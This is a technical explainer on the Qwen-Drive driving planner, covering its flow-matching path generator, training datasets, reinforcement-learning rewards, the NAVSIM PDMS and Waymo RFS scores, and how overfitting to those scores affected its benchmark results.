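The forward position of the last waypoint can serve as an example. Suppose the right answer is 40 metres, which is 40/165 = 0.2424 in scaled form, and the random starting value is −1, or −165 metres. If the planner predicts 0.2424 from the start, the first velocity is

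$$v = \frac{0.2424 - (-1)}{1 - 0} = 1.2424$$

and the first step moves the value by 0.1242, to −0.8758. At *t* = 0.1 the remaining distance is 1.1182, and dividing it by 0.9 gives 1.2424 again. A perfect prediction therefore produces ten equal steps of 20.5 metres.

A real planner's prediction changes as the noise decreases. The two right-hand columns of the table show a made-up example in which the prediction starts at 30 metres and rises by one metre per step.

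| *t* | Scaled value, prediction always 40 m | The same value in metres | Changing prediction (m) | Value with changing prediction (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | −1.0000 | −165.0 | 30 | −165.0 |
| 0.1 | −0.8758 | −144.5 | 31 | −145.5 |
| 0.2 | −0.7515 | −124.0 | 32 | −125.9 |
| 0.3 | −0.6273 | −103.5 | 33 | −106.2 |
| 0.4 | −0.5030 | −83.0 | 34 | −86.3 |
| 0.5 | −0.3788 | −62.5 | 35 | −66.2 |
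| 0.6 | −0.2545 | −42.0 | 36 | −46.0 |
| 0.7 | −0.1303 | −21.5 | 37 | −25.5 |
| 0.8 | −0.0061 | −1.0 | 38 | −4.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.1182 | 19.5 | 39 | 16.7 |
| 1.0 | 0.2424 | 40.0 | – | 39.0 |

The second run ends at exactly 39 metres, the endpoint predicted at *t* = 0.9. This always happens, because the last step has a length of 0.1 and the velocity formula divides by 1 − 0.9, which is also 0.1:

$$\tau_{1.0} = \tau_{0.9} + 0.1 \times \frac{\hat\tau_1 - \tau_{0.9}}{0.1} = \hat\tau_1$$

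The first step covers a tenth of the distance to the predicted endpoint, the second covers a ninth of the remaining distance, and the last covers all the remaining distance. Earlier predictions affect the result only by changing the planner's input at the next step.

The planner still needs multiple steps. At *t* = 0 the input is pure noise and doesn't indicate which path to choose, so the planner's best prediction is close to the average of all the paths that suit the scene. A single step would land on that average. *Optimal Transport Flow Matching by Design* (2026) explains that each pair of noise and data defines a straight line, but the network has to average the directions of conflicting lines. The route it follows is therefore curved, and small steps track a curve better than one big step. Along the way, the numbers start to resemble one possible path more than the others, and the predictions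 shift towards it.

The planner can still blend different paths at its last prediction. In training, the noise left at *t* = 0.9 has a standard deviation of 16.5 metres forwards and 2.5 metres sideways at each waypoint. This noise is independent at each waypoint, but the paths for waiting and passing differ consistently across dozens of waypoints. The planner should therefore be able to distinguish them. Paths that differ by only a few tens of centimetres are much harder to distinguish, so the planner will probably average them, which usually does little harm.

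Each new set of random numbers gives a new path. The sample code in the model card generates six paths for one scene, and the planner can produce all six from a single run of the VLM.

### Why the planner predicts the endpoint

The planner predicts the endpoint because, according to the team, this makes it less sensitive to sensor noise in paths from different datasets. The team doesn't report results for a planner that predicts velocity, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

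Any advantage of predicting the endpoint τ<sub>1</sub> instead of the velocity τ<sub>1</sub> − τ<sub>0</sub> must come from what the network has to produce. The velocity contains the random starting numbers τ<sub>0</sub>, so a network that predicts it has to reproduce their jagged pattern, while a network that predicts the endpoint only has to output something that looks like a path. Sensor noise can't explain an advantage because it affects both training targets. If a recorded position is 20 centimetres off, the error is in τ<sub>1</sub> and therefore also in the velocity.

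Li and He make a similar argument for images. Natural images occupy a small part of the space of all possible pixel values, while noise fills all of it, so a clean image should be easier for a network of limited size to predict. In a toy experiment, they embedded two-dimensional data in spaces of up to 512 dimensions and trained a small network to generate it. With 512 dimensions, only the version that predicted clean data worked.

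The first half of this argument applies to driving paths, because a car can't jump from place to place and the 150 numbers describing its path vary together in a few smooth ways. But the networks in that experiment failed because they had too few internal numbers to represent all the noise. Qwen's planner has 1,024 internal numbers for each waypoint and only three noisy numbers to represent, so the advantage is probably smaller than it is for images.

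### The smoothness terms

Two small terms complete the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{plan}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{fm}} + 2\times10^{-4}\,\mathcal{L}_{\Delta^1} + 2\times10^{-5}\,\mathcal{L}_{\Delta^2}$$

The first loss compares the predicted and recorded paths by the differences between neighbouring waypoints, which correspond to speed. The second compares them by the changes in those differences, which correspond to acceleration. Both use a Huber penalty, which grows with the square of small errors but only in proportion to large ones, so a few bad recordings don't dominate training.

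These terms penalise errors that a position term alone would miss. A path that is always 10 centimetres too far forwards has the same squared position error as one that alternates between 10 centimetres too far forwards and 10 centimetres too far back. But in the second path, the distance between waypoints is wrong by 20 centimetres every tenth of a second, which is a speed error of 2 m/s, and the implied acceleration is wrong by 40 m/s², about four times gravity. Because the terms compare the plan with the recording, they don't penalise hard braking when the human driver braked hard.

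It's unclear how much the terms contribute. If the team takes plain differences between scaled waypoints, the terms add less than a thousandth to the main loss for the zigzag path. If the team also divides by the time between waypoints, the terms can outweigh the main loss at *t* = 0. The formula is consistent with either calculation, and the team doesn't report a run without the terms.

### Stage 3 and the planning data

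In Stage 3, the team trained the Planning Expert on about 2.83 million samples from four datasets. NAVSIM and OpenScene both derive from nuPlan, an earlier driving dataset, but the team treated them as separate sources because the cars in them move differently. The team's data figures combine the two.

| Source | Samples | Share | Recorded clips | Samples per clip | Samples with planning reasoning |
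|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAVSIM and OpenScene | 890,000 | 31% | 2,500 | about 360 | 78,000, all from NAVSIM |
| WOD-E2E | 557,000 | 20% | 2,000 | about 280 | 142,000 |
| PAI-AV | 1,380,000 | 49% | 156,000 | about 9 | 465,000 |

PAI-AV provides half of the samples but 97% of the clips. Because the dataset is much larger than the others, the team kept only a few evenly spaced frames from each PAI-AV clip. Samples from one clip often show the same street a moment apart, so PAI-AV probably supplies most of the variety. The planner was still improving when the team had used all of the PAI-AV data.

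The prompt includes planning reasoning in 24.2% of the samples. Stage 3 has no loss for text, so the planner learns only to match the recorded path, whether or not the prompt includes reasoning. Training on both kinds of prompt prepares the SFT planner to work with or without reasoning.

The datasets record motion in different ways, so the team converted each path to 50 waypoints at ten per second. For NAVSIM and OpenScene, it read positions and headings at that rate from the nuPlan database. For PAI-AV, it resampled the recorded motion.

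WOD-E2E needed more work because it gives future positions only four times a second. The team added the car's current position, fitted a natural cubic spline (a smooth curve that passes through every point), and sampled the curve every tenth of a second. Only ten of the 50 resulting waypoints fall at times Waymo recorded, and the other 40 are interpolated. The curve could miss brief braking between two recorded points.

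The team also calculated the headings from the curve. With velocity (*v*<sub>x</sub>, *v*<sub>y</sub>) and acceleration (*a*<sub>x</sub>, *a*<sub>y</sub>), the rate at which the car turns is

$$\dot\theta = \frac{v_x a_y - v_y a_x}{v_x^2 + v_y^2}$$

A car that drives straight ahead at 10 m/s and accelerates to the left at 2 m/s² turns at 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) per second. Adding up these changes in direction gives the heading at each waypoint. The team set the turn rate to zero below 0.3 m/s, because dividing by a very low speed would turn small position errors into large, false rotations of a stationary car. It also discarded samples with accelerations above 9.8 m/s² and used a limit of 1.2 radians (69 degrees) per second to catch implausible turns.

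The vision encoder and the VLM stay frozen in Stage 3, so training the planner can't correct the VLM's stored keys and values or add information they lack, such as how far away a cyclist is.

To compare VLMs, the team trained three planners on the Waymo data alone, each with a different frozen VLM, and scored them on Waymo's ten-point scale of human ratings. The planner scored 7.88 with the original Qwen3.5-4B, 7.91 with a version trained on the text examples of Stage 2, and 7.96 with a version that also had the 3D training. So the planner did almost as well with a VLM that hadn't been taught anything about driving. The general model may already encode most of what the planner needs, or the past path, speed and navigation command may be enough for many scenes, so that the VLM matters little. A planner trained without the pictures would help to distinguish between these explanations, but the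 team doesn't report one.

### Alpamayo-R1 and planners that write waypoints

NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a similar way to generate paths. A separate action expert, trained by flow matching, uses the VLM's stored keys and values and generates a path in ten Euler steps. The expert predicts the flow velocity directly.

The most important difference is that Alpamayo-R1's expert generates 64 pairs of acceleration and curvature values, which a simple model of vehicle motion converts into waypoints. NVIDIA's team first tried generating positions, but found that sensor noise often made training converge less well. The team also smooths the recorded motion when calculating the training targets. Qwen's team tries to solve the same problem by predicting the endpoint.

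When a planner outputs acceleration and curvature, position and heading always agree because both are calculated from the same motion. Qwen's planner predicts position and heading separately, so its output format allows a waypoint to face left while the path runs straight on. But errors in acceleration build up, and a constant error of 0.1 m/s² puts the position off by 1.25 metres after five seconds. A planner that outputs positions can get the last waypoint right even if an earlier one is wrong.

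Alpamayo-R1's expert is also about twice as large as Qwen's, with 2.28 billion parameters according to *OOM-Free Alpamayo via CPU-GPU Memory Swapping for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026). Each of its 36 layers has its own set of keys and values from the matching VLM layer, whereas the 32 layers of Qwen's planner share eight sets. The Qwen expert's smaller size may not hurt its planning much. When Kim and colleagues removed almost 94% of the channels in the feed-forward parts of Alpamayo-1.5's expert, after trimming its VLM, the open-loop errors hardly changed.

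Some other planners have no separate generator and let the language model write the waypoints. DriveMA-2B works this way, and zwc2003 notes that it has the same architecture and loading interface as the Qwen model underneath. That makes it simpler to build and run. Qwen-Drive's VLM can also write a path, but it produces one token at a time. Writing 50 waypoints in its format would take more than a thousand characters, so the whole VLM would have to run hundreds of times in sequence. The Planning Expert is much smaller and handles all the waypoints at once, so it needs only ten runs.

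NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1 uses both methods. During training, its VLM learns to produce each path as 128 special tokens, which puts the reasoning and the driving in one sequence. In use, the faster flow-matching expert generates the path. Qwen's VLM was also trained to write paths, in Stage 2.

Even with a fast planner, the whole system can be slow if the VLM writes out its reasoning first. In Alpamayo-R1, generating text takes 78.5% of the running time, according to the memory-swapping study.

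## How reinforcement learning changed the planner

After Stage 3, the planner could imitate recorded drives. In Stage 4, the Qwen team used reinforcement learning to turn Qwen-Drive-1.0-SFT into Qwen-Drive-1.0-RL. They had the planner propose several paths for each scene, scored them, and adjusted its weights to make the better ones more likely.

### What imitation leaves out

The imitation loss has the same weakness as an open-loop test. It measures only how far the planned path is from a single recorded one, so it penalises safe alternatives and does not account for how close the path comes to an obstacle. *Qwen-Drive-1.0* says the loss is particularly likely to penalise safe driving when training combines datasets whose cars move in different ways.

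The usual measure of distance is the average displacement error (ADE), the mean distance in metres between the planned and recorded positions at the same moments:

$$\text{ADE}_n = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\sqrt{(\hat{x}_k - x_k)^2 + (\hat{y}_k - y_k)^2}$$

Here (*x̂*<sub>k</sub>, *ŷ*<sub>k</sub>) is the planned position at waypoint *k* and (*x*<sub>k</sub>, *y*<sub>k</sub>) the recorded one. With *n* = 50, the formula covers the whole five seconds. If a plan matches the recording except that the car drives 1 m/s more slowly, the car ends up 5 metres behind and the ADE is 2.55 metres. The ADE doesn't measure whether driving more slowly was sensible.

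*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared the distance errors of seven driving models with their scores in a closed-loop simulator. The rank correlation was −0.36, which could easily be due to chance with so few models. UniAD had the smallest distance error but the second-lowest driving score.

### PDMS, a score from a short simulation

*NAVSIM* (2024), the paper that introduced the benchmark, proposes the Predictive Driver Model Score (PDMS) as an alternative. A simulated controller steers the car along the first four seconds of the plan while the other road users repeat their recorded motion. A program then calculates five subscores between 0 and 1:

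| Subscore | How the program sets it |
|---|---|
| No collision (NC) | 0 if the car is at fault in a collision with a road user, 0.5 if it hits a static object, otherwise 1 |
| Driveable area (DAC) | 0 if the car leaves the driveable area, otherwise 1 |
| Ego progress (EP) | Distance covered along the route, as a share of what a rule-based planner could safely cover |
| Time to collision (TTC) | 0 if the car would soon hit another vehicle by holding its speed and heading, otherwise 1 |
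| Comfort (C) | 1 if acceleration and its rate of change stay within set limits, otherwise 0 |

The first two multiply a weighted mean of the other three:

$$\text{PDMS} = \text{NC}\times\text{DAC}\times\frac{5\,\text{EP} + 5\,\text{TTC} + 2\,\text{C}}{12}$$

Suppose the car passes a stopped delivery van smoothly, keeps a safe margin and covers 80% of the reference distance. Its score is 1 × 1 × (4 + 5 + 2)/12, or 0.92. If it cuts in so close to another vehicle that the TTC subscore drops to 0, the score falls to 0.50. If it leaves the driveable area, the score is 0, however much progress it makes. Papers usually multiply the average over all scenes by 100.

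Human drivers score 94.8 on the standard test. They lose points almost entirely on progress, where they travel 87.5% of the rule-based planner's distance. The score doesn't cover stop signs or traffic lights, and the car loses no points when another vehicle hits it from behind.

### RFS, a score from human ratings

*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons for basing Waymo's Rater Feedback Score (RFS) on human judgement instead of using PDMS. PDMS needs the position of every obstacle, which is hard to label when the obstacle is a flock of birds, and it penalises a car that leaves the road briefly to avoid an accident.

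For each scene, a motion model generated up to 64 possible paths, and software narrowed them to a small, varied set. Trained raters chose three of these and rated each from 0 to 10. They started at 10 and took off two points for a problem with safety, legality or reaction time, and one for needless braking or inefficient driving. They could deduct more when several problems occurred together. At least one of the three paths had to be rated 6 or more, which counted as acceptable.

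A new plan gets the full rating of one of these paths if it stays within a rectangular tolerance around it. Outside the tolerance, the score falls off exponentially:

$$s = r \times 0.1^{\max(m-1,\,0)}, \qquad m = \max\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{lng}}}{\tau_{\text{lng}}}, \frac{\Delta_{\text{lat}}}{\tau_{\text{lat}}}\right)$$

In this formula, *r* is the path's rating, Δ<sub>lng</sub> and Δ<sub>lat</sub> are the plan's distances from that path along and across the direction of travel, and τ<sub>lng</sub> and τ<sub>lat</sub> are the tolerances. At speeds of 11 m/s (40 km/h) or more, the tolerances are 4 metres along and 1 metre across at three seconds, and 7.2 metres along and 1.8 metres across at five seconds. They shrink as the speed falls, reaching half these values at 1.4 m/s.

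The program takes the best score from the three rated paths, averages the results at three and five seconds, and raises anything below 4 to 4. For example, at 6.2 m/s the tolerances are 75% of their full values. If a plan follows a path rated 9 and is within the tolerance at three seconds, but is 1.62 metres to one side at five seconds, it exceeds the 1.35-metre limit by a ratio *m* of 1.2. Its score at five seconds is therefore 9 × 0.1<sup>0.2</sup>, or 5.7. If neither of the other two paths gives a better score, the plan's RFS is the average of 9 and 5.7, about 7.3.

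The benchmark's overall RFS is the mean of the scores for eleven kinds of scene, such as construction zones and cut-ins, according to *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026).

RFS and ADE often disagree. In Waymo's comparison of submitted models, WayNet's ADE of 2.8 metres was among the best, but its RFS was well below most of the others'. HMVLM showed the reverse pattern. RFS also has gaps. The formula scores a plan at only two moments, so a plan that swerves after one second and recovers by the third can still get a 10. A plan that turns right when all three rated paths turn left still gets a 4.

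### Eight attempts at each scene

The team trained on 15,000 scenes from NAVSIM, 15,000 from PAI-AV and 479 from Waymo. The NAVSIM scenes were balanced across navigation commands. The Waymo scenes are from the validation set, the only part of that dataset with published human ratings.

For each scene, the frozen VLM writes eight reasoning texts, and the planner generates one path for each. All eight paths start from the same random numbers, so they differ only because of the texts and the disturbances the team adds near the end.

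A path may score well because its text called for stopping, even though its random disturbance contributed nothing. Training leaves the VLM unchanged, so the update can't make that text more likely and instead makes the disturbance more likely. Because the disturbances are random, this misplaced credit should roughly average out over many scenes, but it makes the learning signal noisier.

### Disturbing the last three steps

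A program can score a finished path with PDMS or RFS, but the team can't trace that score back through the simulation to each weight in the planner, as it can with an ordinary loss. Reinforcement learning avoids this by comparing the results of random choices and making the successful ones more likely. The planner therefore has to make random choices with known probabilities, but its normal ten-step solver makes none after drawing the starting noise.

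*Flow-GRPO* (2025) describes a solution for flow-matching generators in general. It adds randomness to the solver's steps and corrects for it so that the samples at each stage keep their original distribution. The Qwen team adds randomness only to the last three steps, at *t* = 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. The earlier *FlowSE-GRPO* (2026), a paper on removing noise from speech, instead follows methods that confine the randomness to a window of early steps.

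The team's reason is that later disturbances affect the finished path more directly. The final disturbance is added to the path itself. The two before it affect the path almost entirely by changing the input to the planner's last prediction, because the solver's last step goes all the way to the predicted endpoint.

The shape of the disturbance also matters. If each waypoint moved independently by about 1.7 metres, the distance between neighbours would typically change by 2.4 metres, which is a speed error of 24 m/s at ten waypoints per second. All such paths would be undriveable, so comparing them would reveal little about good driving.

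The team therefore builds each disturbance from six smooth cosine curves that run along the 50 waypoints. It draws six random numbers for the forward positions, six for the sideways positions and six for the headings, and these 18 numbers determine how much of each curve to add. The result is a path that shifts or bends as a whole:

$$\tau^{(k+1)} = \mu^{(k)} + \sigma\,\Phi Z_k, \qquad \sigma = 0.03$$

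Here μ<sup>(k)</sup> is where step *k* would have ended without the disturbance, Φ contains the six curves and *Z*<sub>k</sub> the 18 random numbers.

The team puts the average size of a disturbance at about 1.7 metres along the road and 0.26 metres across it. This is easy to check. The squared values of each curve add up to 1 over the 50 waypoints, so the six curves together have a total variance of 6σ², spread over 50 points. The standard deviation at a typical waypoint is

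$$0.03\times\sqrt{\frac{6}{50}} \approx 0.0104$$

in scaled numbers. Multiplying by the planner's scales of 165 metres, 25 metres and 90 degrees gives 1.7 metres, 0.26 metres and 0.9 degrees, so the team's figures are right.

But they are averages along the path. If the team uses the standard set of cosine curves, the disturbance is larger at both ends, about 2.3 metres in the direction of the road. It would therefore move even the first waypoint, a tenth of a second ahead, much further than a real car could deviate in that time.

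### The restoring correction

A disturbance can move a half-finished path into a region that the planner rarely saw in training, where its next prediction may be poor. The team adds a small pull in the other direction. In training, half-finished paths at time *t* are scattered around *t*τ<sub>1</sub> with a standard deviation of 1 − *t*. The correction uses the predicted endpoint τ̂<sub>1</sub> to estimate that centre and moves the path towards it:

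$$\mu^{(k)} = \tau^{(k)} + 0.1\,v + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,s, \qquad s = -\frac{\tau^{(k)} - t\,\hat\tau_1}{(1-t)^2}$$

The first two terms are the solver's ordinary step, and the third is the correction. With σ = 0.03, the correction closes 0.5% of the distance to the centre at *t* = 0.7, 1.1% at 0.8 and 4.5% at 0.9.

The formula was derived for noise that can move the path in any direction, but the team's disturbances are limited to combinations of six curves. The correction therefore doesn't preserve the original distribution exactly, and the team calls it approximate.

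### From scores to an update

Once all eight paths have a reward *R*<sub>i</sub>, the team compares each with the group's average:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\sigma_R}$$

The result is the group-relative advantage. *R̄* is the mean reward of the eight paths, and σ<sub>R</sub> is the standard deviation of their rewards (the team adds a tiny constant to the denominator so that it can't be zero). A path whose reward is one standard deviation above the mean has an advantage of 1. Many other reinforcement learning methods train a second network to predict the expected reward in each scene, but this one uses the group's mean instead.

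The planner then learns by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rl}} = -\frac{1}{8\times 3}\sum_{i=1}^{8}\sum_{w=0}^{2} 0.6^{\,2-w}\,A_i\,\log\pi_{i,w}$$

where π<sub>i,w</sub> measures how likely the planner was to make the random move it made in path *i* at disturbed step *w*. It is highest when the planner's own result for the step, μ, matches where the disturbed path went. If the advantage is positive, the update moves μ towards the disturbed path, and if it is negative, the update moves μ away. So if a disturbance that left more room beside the van earned a higher reward, the planner learns to leave a little more room itself.

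The discount factor of 0.6 gives the three steps weights of 0.36, 0.6 and 1. The last step counts most because it affects the path most directly. The team uses each group of paths for one update, then generates new ones, so the planner learns from its current behaviour.

According to *Dynamic-TreeRPO* (2025), earlier methods of this type usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, to avoid over-optimising the reward. The loss the Qwen team gives has no such term. Instead, the rewards include distance from the recorded drive, which limits change in a different way.

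### The reward for each dataset

For NAVSIM and Waymo, the team adds a distance term to the benchmark's own score. PAI-AV has no such score, so its reward consists only of distances:

$$R_{\text{NAVSIM}} = \text{PDMS}' + 2\times\frac{2-\text{ADE}}{10}$$

$$R_{\text{Waymo}} = \text{RFS} + 2\,(2-\text{ADE})$$

$$R_{\text{PAI-AV}} = (2-\text{ADE}_{5\text{s}}) + 2.5\,(2-\text{ADE}_{1\text{s}}) + (2-\text{ADE}_{2\text{s}}) + 0.5\,(2-\text{ADE}_{3\text{s}}) + 0.25\,(2-\text{ADE}_{4\text{s}})$$

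The ADE in the first two formulas covers all five seconds. The 2 inside each bracket has no effect on training, because the advantage subtracts the group's average.

PDMS′ weights progress, time to collision and comfort at 6, 4 and 2, instead of the official PDMS weights of 5, 5 and 2. In the earlier example, the car that cut in too closely would score 0.57 instead of 0.50, so the reward penalizes close passes somewhat less if the car makes progress. The team evaluates the finished planner with the official weights.

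The PAI-AV reward gives more weight to positions in the first second, since they affect the car's immediate movement. It still rewards the planner for imitating the recorded drive, and this part of Stage 4 doesn't address the problem that a recording contains only one of several good choices.

The penalty for an extra metre of ADE is a fifth of the scale on both benchmarks: 0.2 on NAVSIM, where PDMS′ runs from 0 to 1, and 2 points on Waymo, where ratings run from 0 to 10. On NAVSIM, this is more than a path loses for failing the comfort test, which is 2/12, or 0.17. On Waymo, RFS never falls below 4, so the penalty is a third of the range of possible scores.

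### When the best-rated path loses

The Waymo reward can rank paths quite differently from the human raters. The table shows four invented paths for one scene and the advantage each would have if grouped together.

| Path | RFS | ADE (m) | Reward | Advantage | Advantage from RFS alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 2.0 | 8 | +0.30 | +0.45 |
| B | 7 | 1.0 | 9 | +1.51 | −0.45 |
| C | 9 | 3.0 | 7 | −0.90 | +1.34 |
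| D | 6 | 1.5 | 7 | −0.90 | −1.34 |

Raters liked C most, but it loses 2 points because it is 3 metres from the recorded path on average. This puts its score below the group's mean of 7.75, so training discourages it exactly as much as D, the path raters liked least. B has a below-average rating, but training encourages it most because it is closest to the recorded path.

If C is a sensible alternative to what the driver did, the distance term reintroduces the flaw that Stage 4 was meant to fix. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) objects more generally that scoring closeness to a recording measures similarity to the recorded driver rather than driving quality.

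A gap of 2 metres between paths from the same starting noise is probably unusual, but the distance term can matter even more when the paths are similar. At higher speeds, a typical disturbance is much smaller than the RFS tolerance, so all eight paths will often lie within the tolerance of the same rated path and get the same RFS, leaving only distance to separate them. Because the advantage divides by the spread of the rewards, differences of a few centimetres then count as much as differences of several rating points in another scene. This casts doubt on the team's claim that the benchmark scores provide the dominant learning signal for NAVSIM and Waymo.

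The same situation is also the best argument for including the distance term, because with RFS alone, eight equal scores would give eight advantages of zero and the planner would learn nothing from the scene. PDMS can have this problem when every path fails. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026), which examines a newer version of PDMS, warns that a reward that drops to zero after any serious violation gives sparse learning signals. If all eight paths leave the road, the distance term still favours the one nearest to a path that a human drove. It also covers all 50 waypoints, while the PDMS reward uses eight and RFS checks two moments.

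### Training with and without the distance term

The team trained four versions of the RL planner to test the reward and the mixture of datasets.

| Training scenes | Distance term added to PDMS and RFS | NAVSIM PDMS | Waymo validation RFS | Waymo validation ADE at 5 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAVSIM only | No | 90.4 | – | – |
| NAVSIM only | Yes | 90.8 | – | – |
| All three | No | 90.6 | 8.68 | 2.24 m |
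| All three | Yes | 90.7 | 8.45 | 1.27 m |

On NAVSIM, the choice made little difference. The four scores are within 0.4 points of each other, and *NAVSIM* reports a standard deviation of 0.56 across three training runs of one model that differed only in random seed. The scores support the team's conclusion that the datasets interfere little with each other, but they don't show that the distance term helps on NAVSIM.

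On Waymo, the term lowered RFS by 0.23 and cut the distance error by almost a metre. The team chose it for the final model to keep the planner from deviating too far from the recorded motion. But the planner trained without it hadn't drifted away from the recordings. Its error on these scenes fell slightly during reinforcement learning, from 2.31 metres to 2.24. The distance-only reward on PAI-AV, which both versions used, may have helped to keep it close.

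The drop to 1.27 metres was also measured on the planner's training scenes, which makes it weaker evidence of improvement. On Waymo's separate test scenes, the final model's distance error was no lower than before reinforcement learning, although its RFS rose. The planner seems to have fitted the 479 recorded drives without getting better at predicting what drivers do elsewhere. The team doesn't give test results for the version without the distance term, so it's unclear which reward leads to better driving in new scenes.

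Results from other models provide some evidence for using human ratings as the reward. Xu and colleagues compare Poutine, trained with RFS as its reward, with AutoVLA, trained with ADE. Poutine reached a test RFS of 7.99, compared with 7.56 for AutoVLA, and gained more from reinforcement learning. Xu and colleagues attribute this mainly to the reward, but the two models also differed in their training data and in how they wrote their reasoning.

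### Training on a benchmark's own score

The RL planner trained on almost the same formulas used to score it on the benchmarks. NAVSIM's test scenes are separate from its training scenes, so the gain there isn't just memorisation. But a planner can learn to score well in new scenes without driving better in ways the formula doesn't measure. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target.

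*Qwen-Drive-1.0* cautions that near the top of the NAVSIM scale, further gains may increasingly come from adapting to the scoring function. Qwen-Drive already scores in that range. *Perception Modules Meet End-to-End Driving* (2026) describes the test as largely saturated, with the best methods scoring above 90. *FPD-Drive* (2026) lists a model called DrivoR at 93.7, 1.1 points below human drivers.

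Across eight models, Wang and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.90 between PDMS and scores for interactive driving in a closed-loop simulator, much stronger than the correlation for distance error. Some models ranked differently on the two measures. SafeDrive, for example, came third on PDMS but fifth in the simulator because its caution led to penalties for driving too slowly. A correlation across finished models also doesn't guarantee that training one model to raise its PDMS will improve its driving by a matching amount.

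In *When the Score Becomes the Target*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) studied this question by testing the released versions of several planners, including both versions of Qwen-Drive, before and after reinforcement learning. They measured aspects of driving that PDMS leaves out. The table compares Qwen-Drive with the smaller version of ReCogDrive, another VLM-based planner, which was trained on PDMS without a distance term.

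| Measure on NAVSIM | Qwen-Drive, before | Qwen-Drive, after | ReCogDrive-2B, before | ReCogDrive-2B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDMS (higher is better) | 87.9 | 90.5 | 86.3 | 90.5 |
| Lane keeping (higher is better) | 0.863 | 0.851 | 0.860 | 0.802 |
| Jitter in heading (radians) | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 1.69 |
| Unevenness of waypoints (m) | 0.116 | 0.212 | 0.105 | 0.288 |
| Largest gap between planned and simulated path (m) | 0.609 | 0.564 | 0.575 | 0.893 |

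An outside test reproduced Qwen-Drive's NAVSIM gain, with scores close to those the team reported. The side effects of reinforcement learning were much milder than in ReCogDrive. Lane keeping got slightly worse, and the simulated car followed the plan a little more closely.

Smoothness declined most clearly. Unevenness here is the largest distance any waypoint moves when it is replaced by the average of its own position and those of its two neighbours. It rose from 0.116 to 0.212 metres. With waypoints half a second apart, this means that the sharpest planned change in speed or direction rose from about 1.4 to 2.5 m/s². Zhu and colleagues attribute the increase mainly to the placement of waypoints along the road, the direction in which the training disturbances were largest.

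This barely affects PDMS, which scores the simulated car's movement after the simulated controller has smoothed out the plan. The RL planner's paths called for peak braking of 1.88 m/s² on average, but the simulated car braked at no more than 0.53 m/s². Across all the planners in the study, only 0.14% of cases failed the comfort subscore. A real car whose controller follows the plan more strictly could give passengers a rougher ride than the score suggests.

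Other omissions from PDMS are more dangerous. In one experiment, the researchers shifted 42 route-following paths sideways into oncoming lanes. The shifted paths went an average of 8.8 metres the wrong way, but the mean PDMS changed by only 0.00002. Reinforcement learning made ReCogDrive slightly worse at keeping to the correct direction of travel, while Qwen-Drive barely changed in this respect.

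The distance term and the smooth disturbances may explain why Qwen-Drive changed less than ReCogDrive. But neither is necessary. A third planner, NoRD, trained on PDMS without a distance term and improved on most of the measures. It chooses from a fixed set of paths taken from human driving, which may have kept its plans realistic. It also started from a much lower score.

The progress subscore is the clearest example of a gain that depended on the test. The reward gives progress extra weight, and the team says reinforcement learning was particularly effective at reducing overly cautious driving on NAVSIM. But in the closed-loop simulator AlpaSim, the RL planner made less progress than the SFT planner, although it left the road half as often.

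## Planning results on recorded drives

The Qwen team tested the SFT and RL planners on scenes that Waymo, NVIDIA and the makers of NAVSIM took from real drives. The SFT results here are for the planner with written reasoning in its input, though the reasoning changed its scores only slightly.

### Waymo scenes the planner had practised on, and new ones

Waymo's *Vision-based End-to-End Driving* sets out the rules of the WOD-E2E benchmark. The benchmark consists of 4,021 recordings of 20 seconds each, chosen for events such as a pedestrian falling off a scooter or a construction zone during a marathon. Waymo says such events occur in less than 0.003% of daily driving. Teams receive 2,037 recordings for training and 479 for validation. They receive only the first 12 seconds of the other 1,505, which make up the test split. They can submit their planned paths to Waymo for scoring at most six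 times every 30 days.

The Qwen team therefore never had the answers for the test split. This makes the test scores harder to influence than the other planning results in *Qwen-Drive-1.0*, which the team calculated itself.

The table compares Qwen-Drive with MindVLA-U1, the driving model with the closest results in the team's tests. ADE is the average distance error over five seconds.

| Planner | Validation RFS | Validation ADE (m) | Test RFS | Test ADE (m) |
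|---|---|---|---|---|
| MindVLA-U1, before reinforcement learning | 7.92 | 2.11 | 7.77 | 2.67 |
| MindVLA-U1, after | 8.20 | 2.28 | 7.87 | 2.66 |
| Qwen-Drive SFT | 7.95 | 2.31 | 7.78 | 2.65 |
| Qwen-Drive RL | 8.45 | 1.27 | 7.91 | 2.67 |

Reinforcement learning raised Qwen-Drive's RFS, the score based on human ratings, from 7.95 to 8.45 on the validation split, where human drivers score 8.13. But the reward used in training came from the ratings of these same scenes. The team acknowledges this and doesn't claim that the model drives better than people.

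On the test split, the gain was 0.13, about a quarter of the gain on the 479 practice scenes. Both models scored about 0.15 lower on the test scenes before reinforcement learning, so those scenes seem to be slightly harder. With reinforcement learning, the gap between Qwen-Drive's practice and test scores grew from 0.17 to 0.54, probably because the planner had closely fitted the practice scenes.

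The Qwen team describes ADE as the distance from the recorded drive, but under the benchmark's rules, Waymo measures it from the path that raters scored highest. If the test figures follow those rules, reinforcement learning brought the plans no closer to that path on average, even though RFS rose.

Both results are possible because RFS has a tolerance, which at 40 km/h or more is 7.2 metres along the road at five seconds. If a plan is 8 metres behind a path rated 9, that part of the score is 7.0, and moving the plan forward by 80 centimetres raises it to 9. In another scene, a plan well inside the tolerance can move 80 centimetres further from the path without lowering its score. Together, these changes raise the average score and leave the average distance about the same.

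### Higher Waymo scores that the team's table omits

The RL planner's test score of 7.91 is the highest in the team's table, 0.04 above MindVLA-U1's. However, DriveMA-2B, which is less than half the size of Qwen-Drive, scores 8.060 according to its Hugging Face model card.

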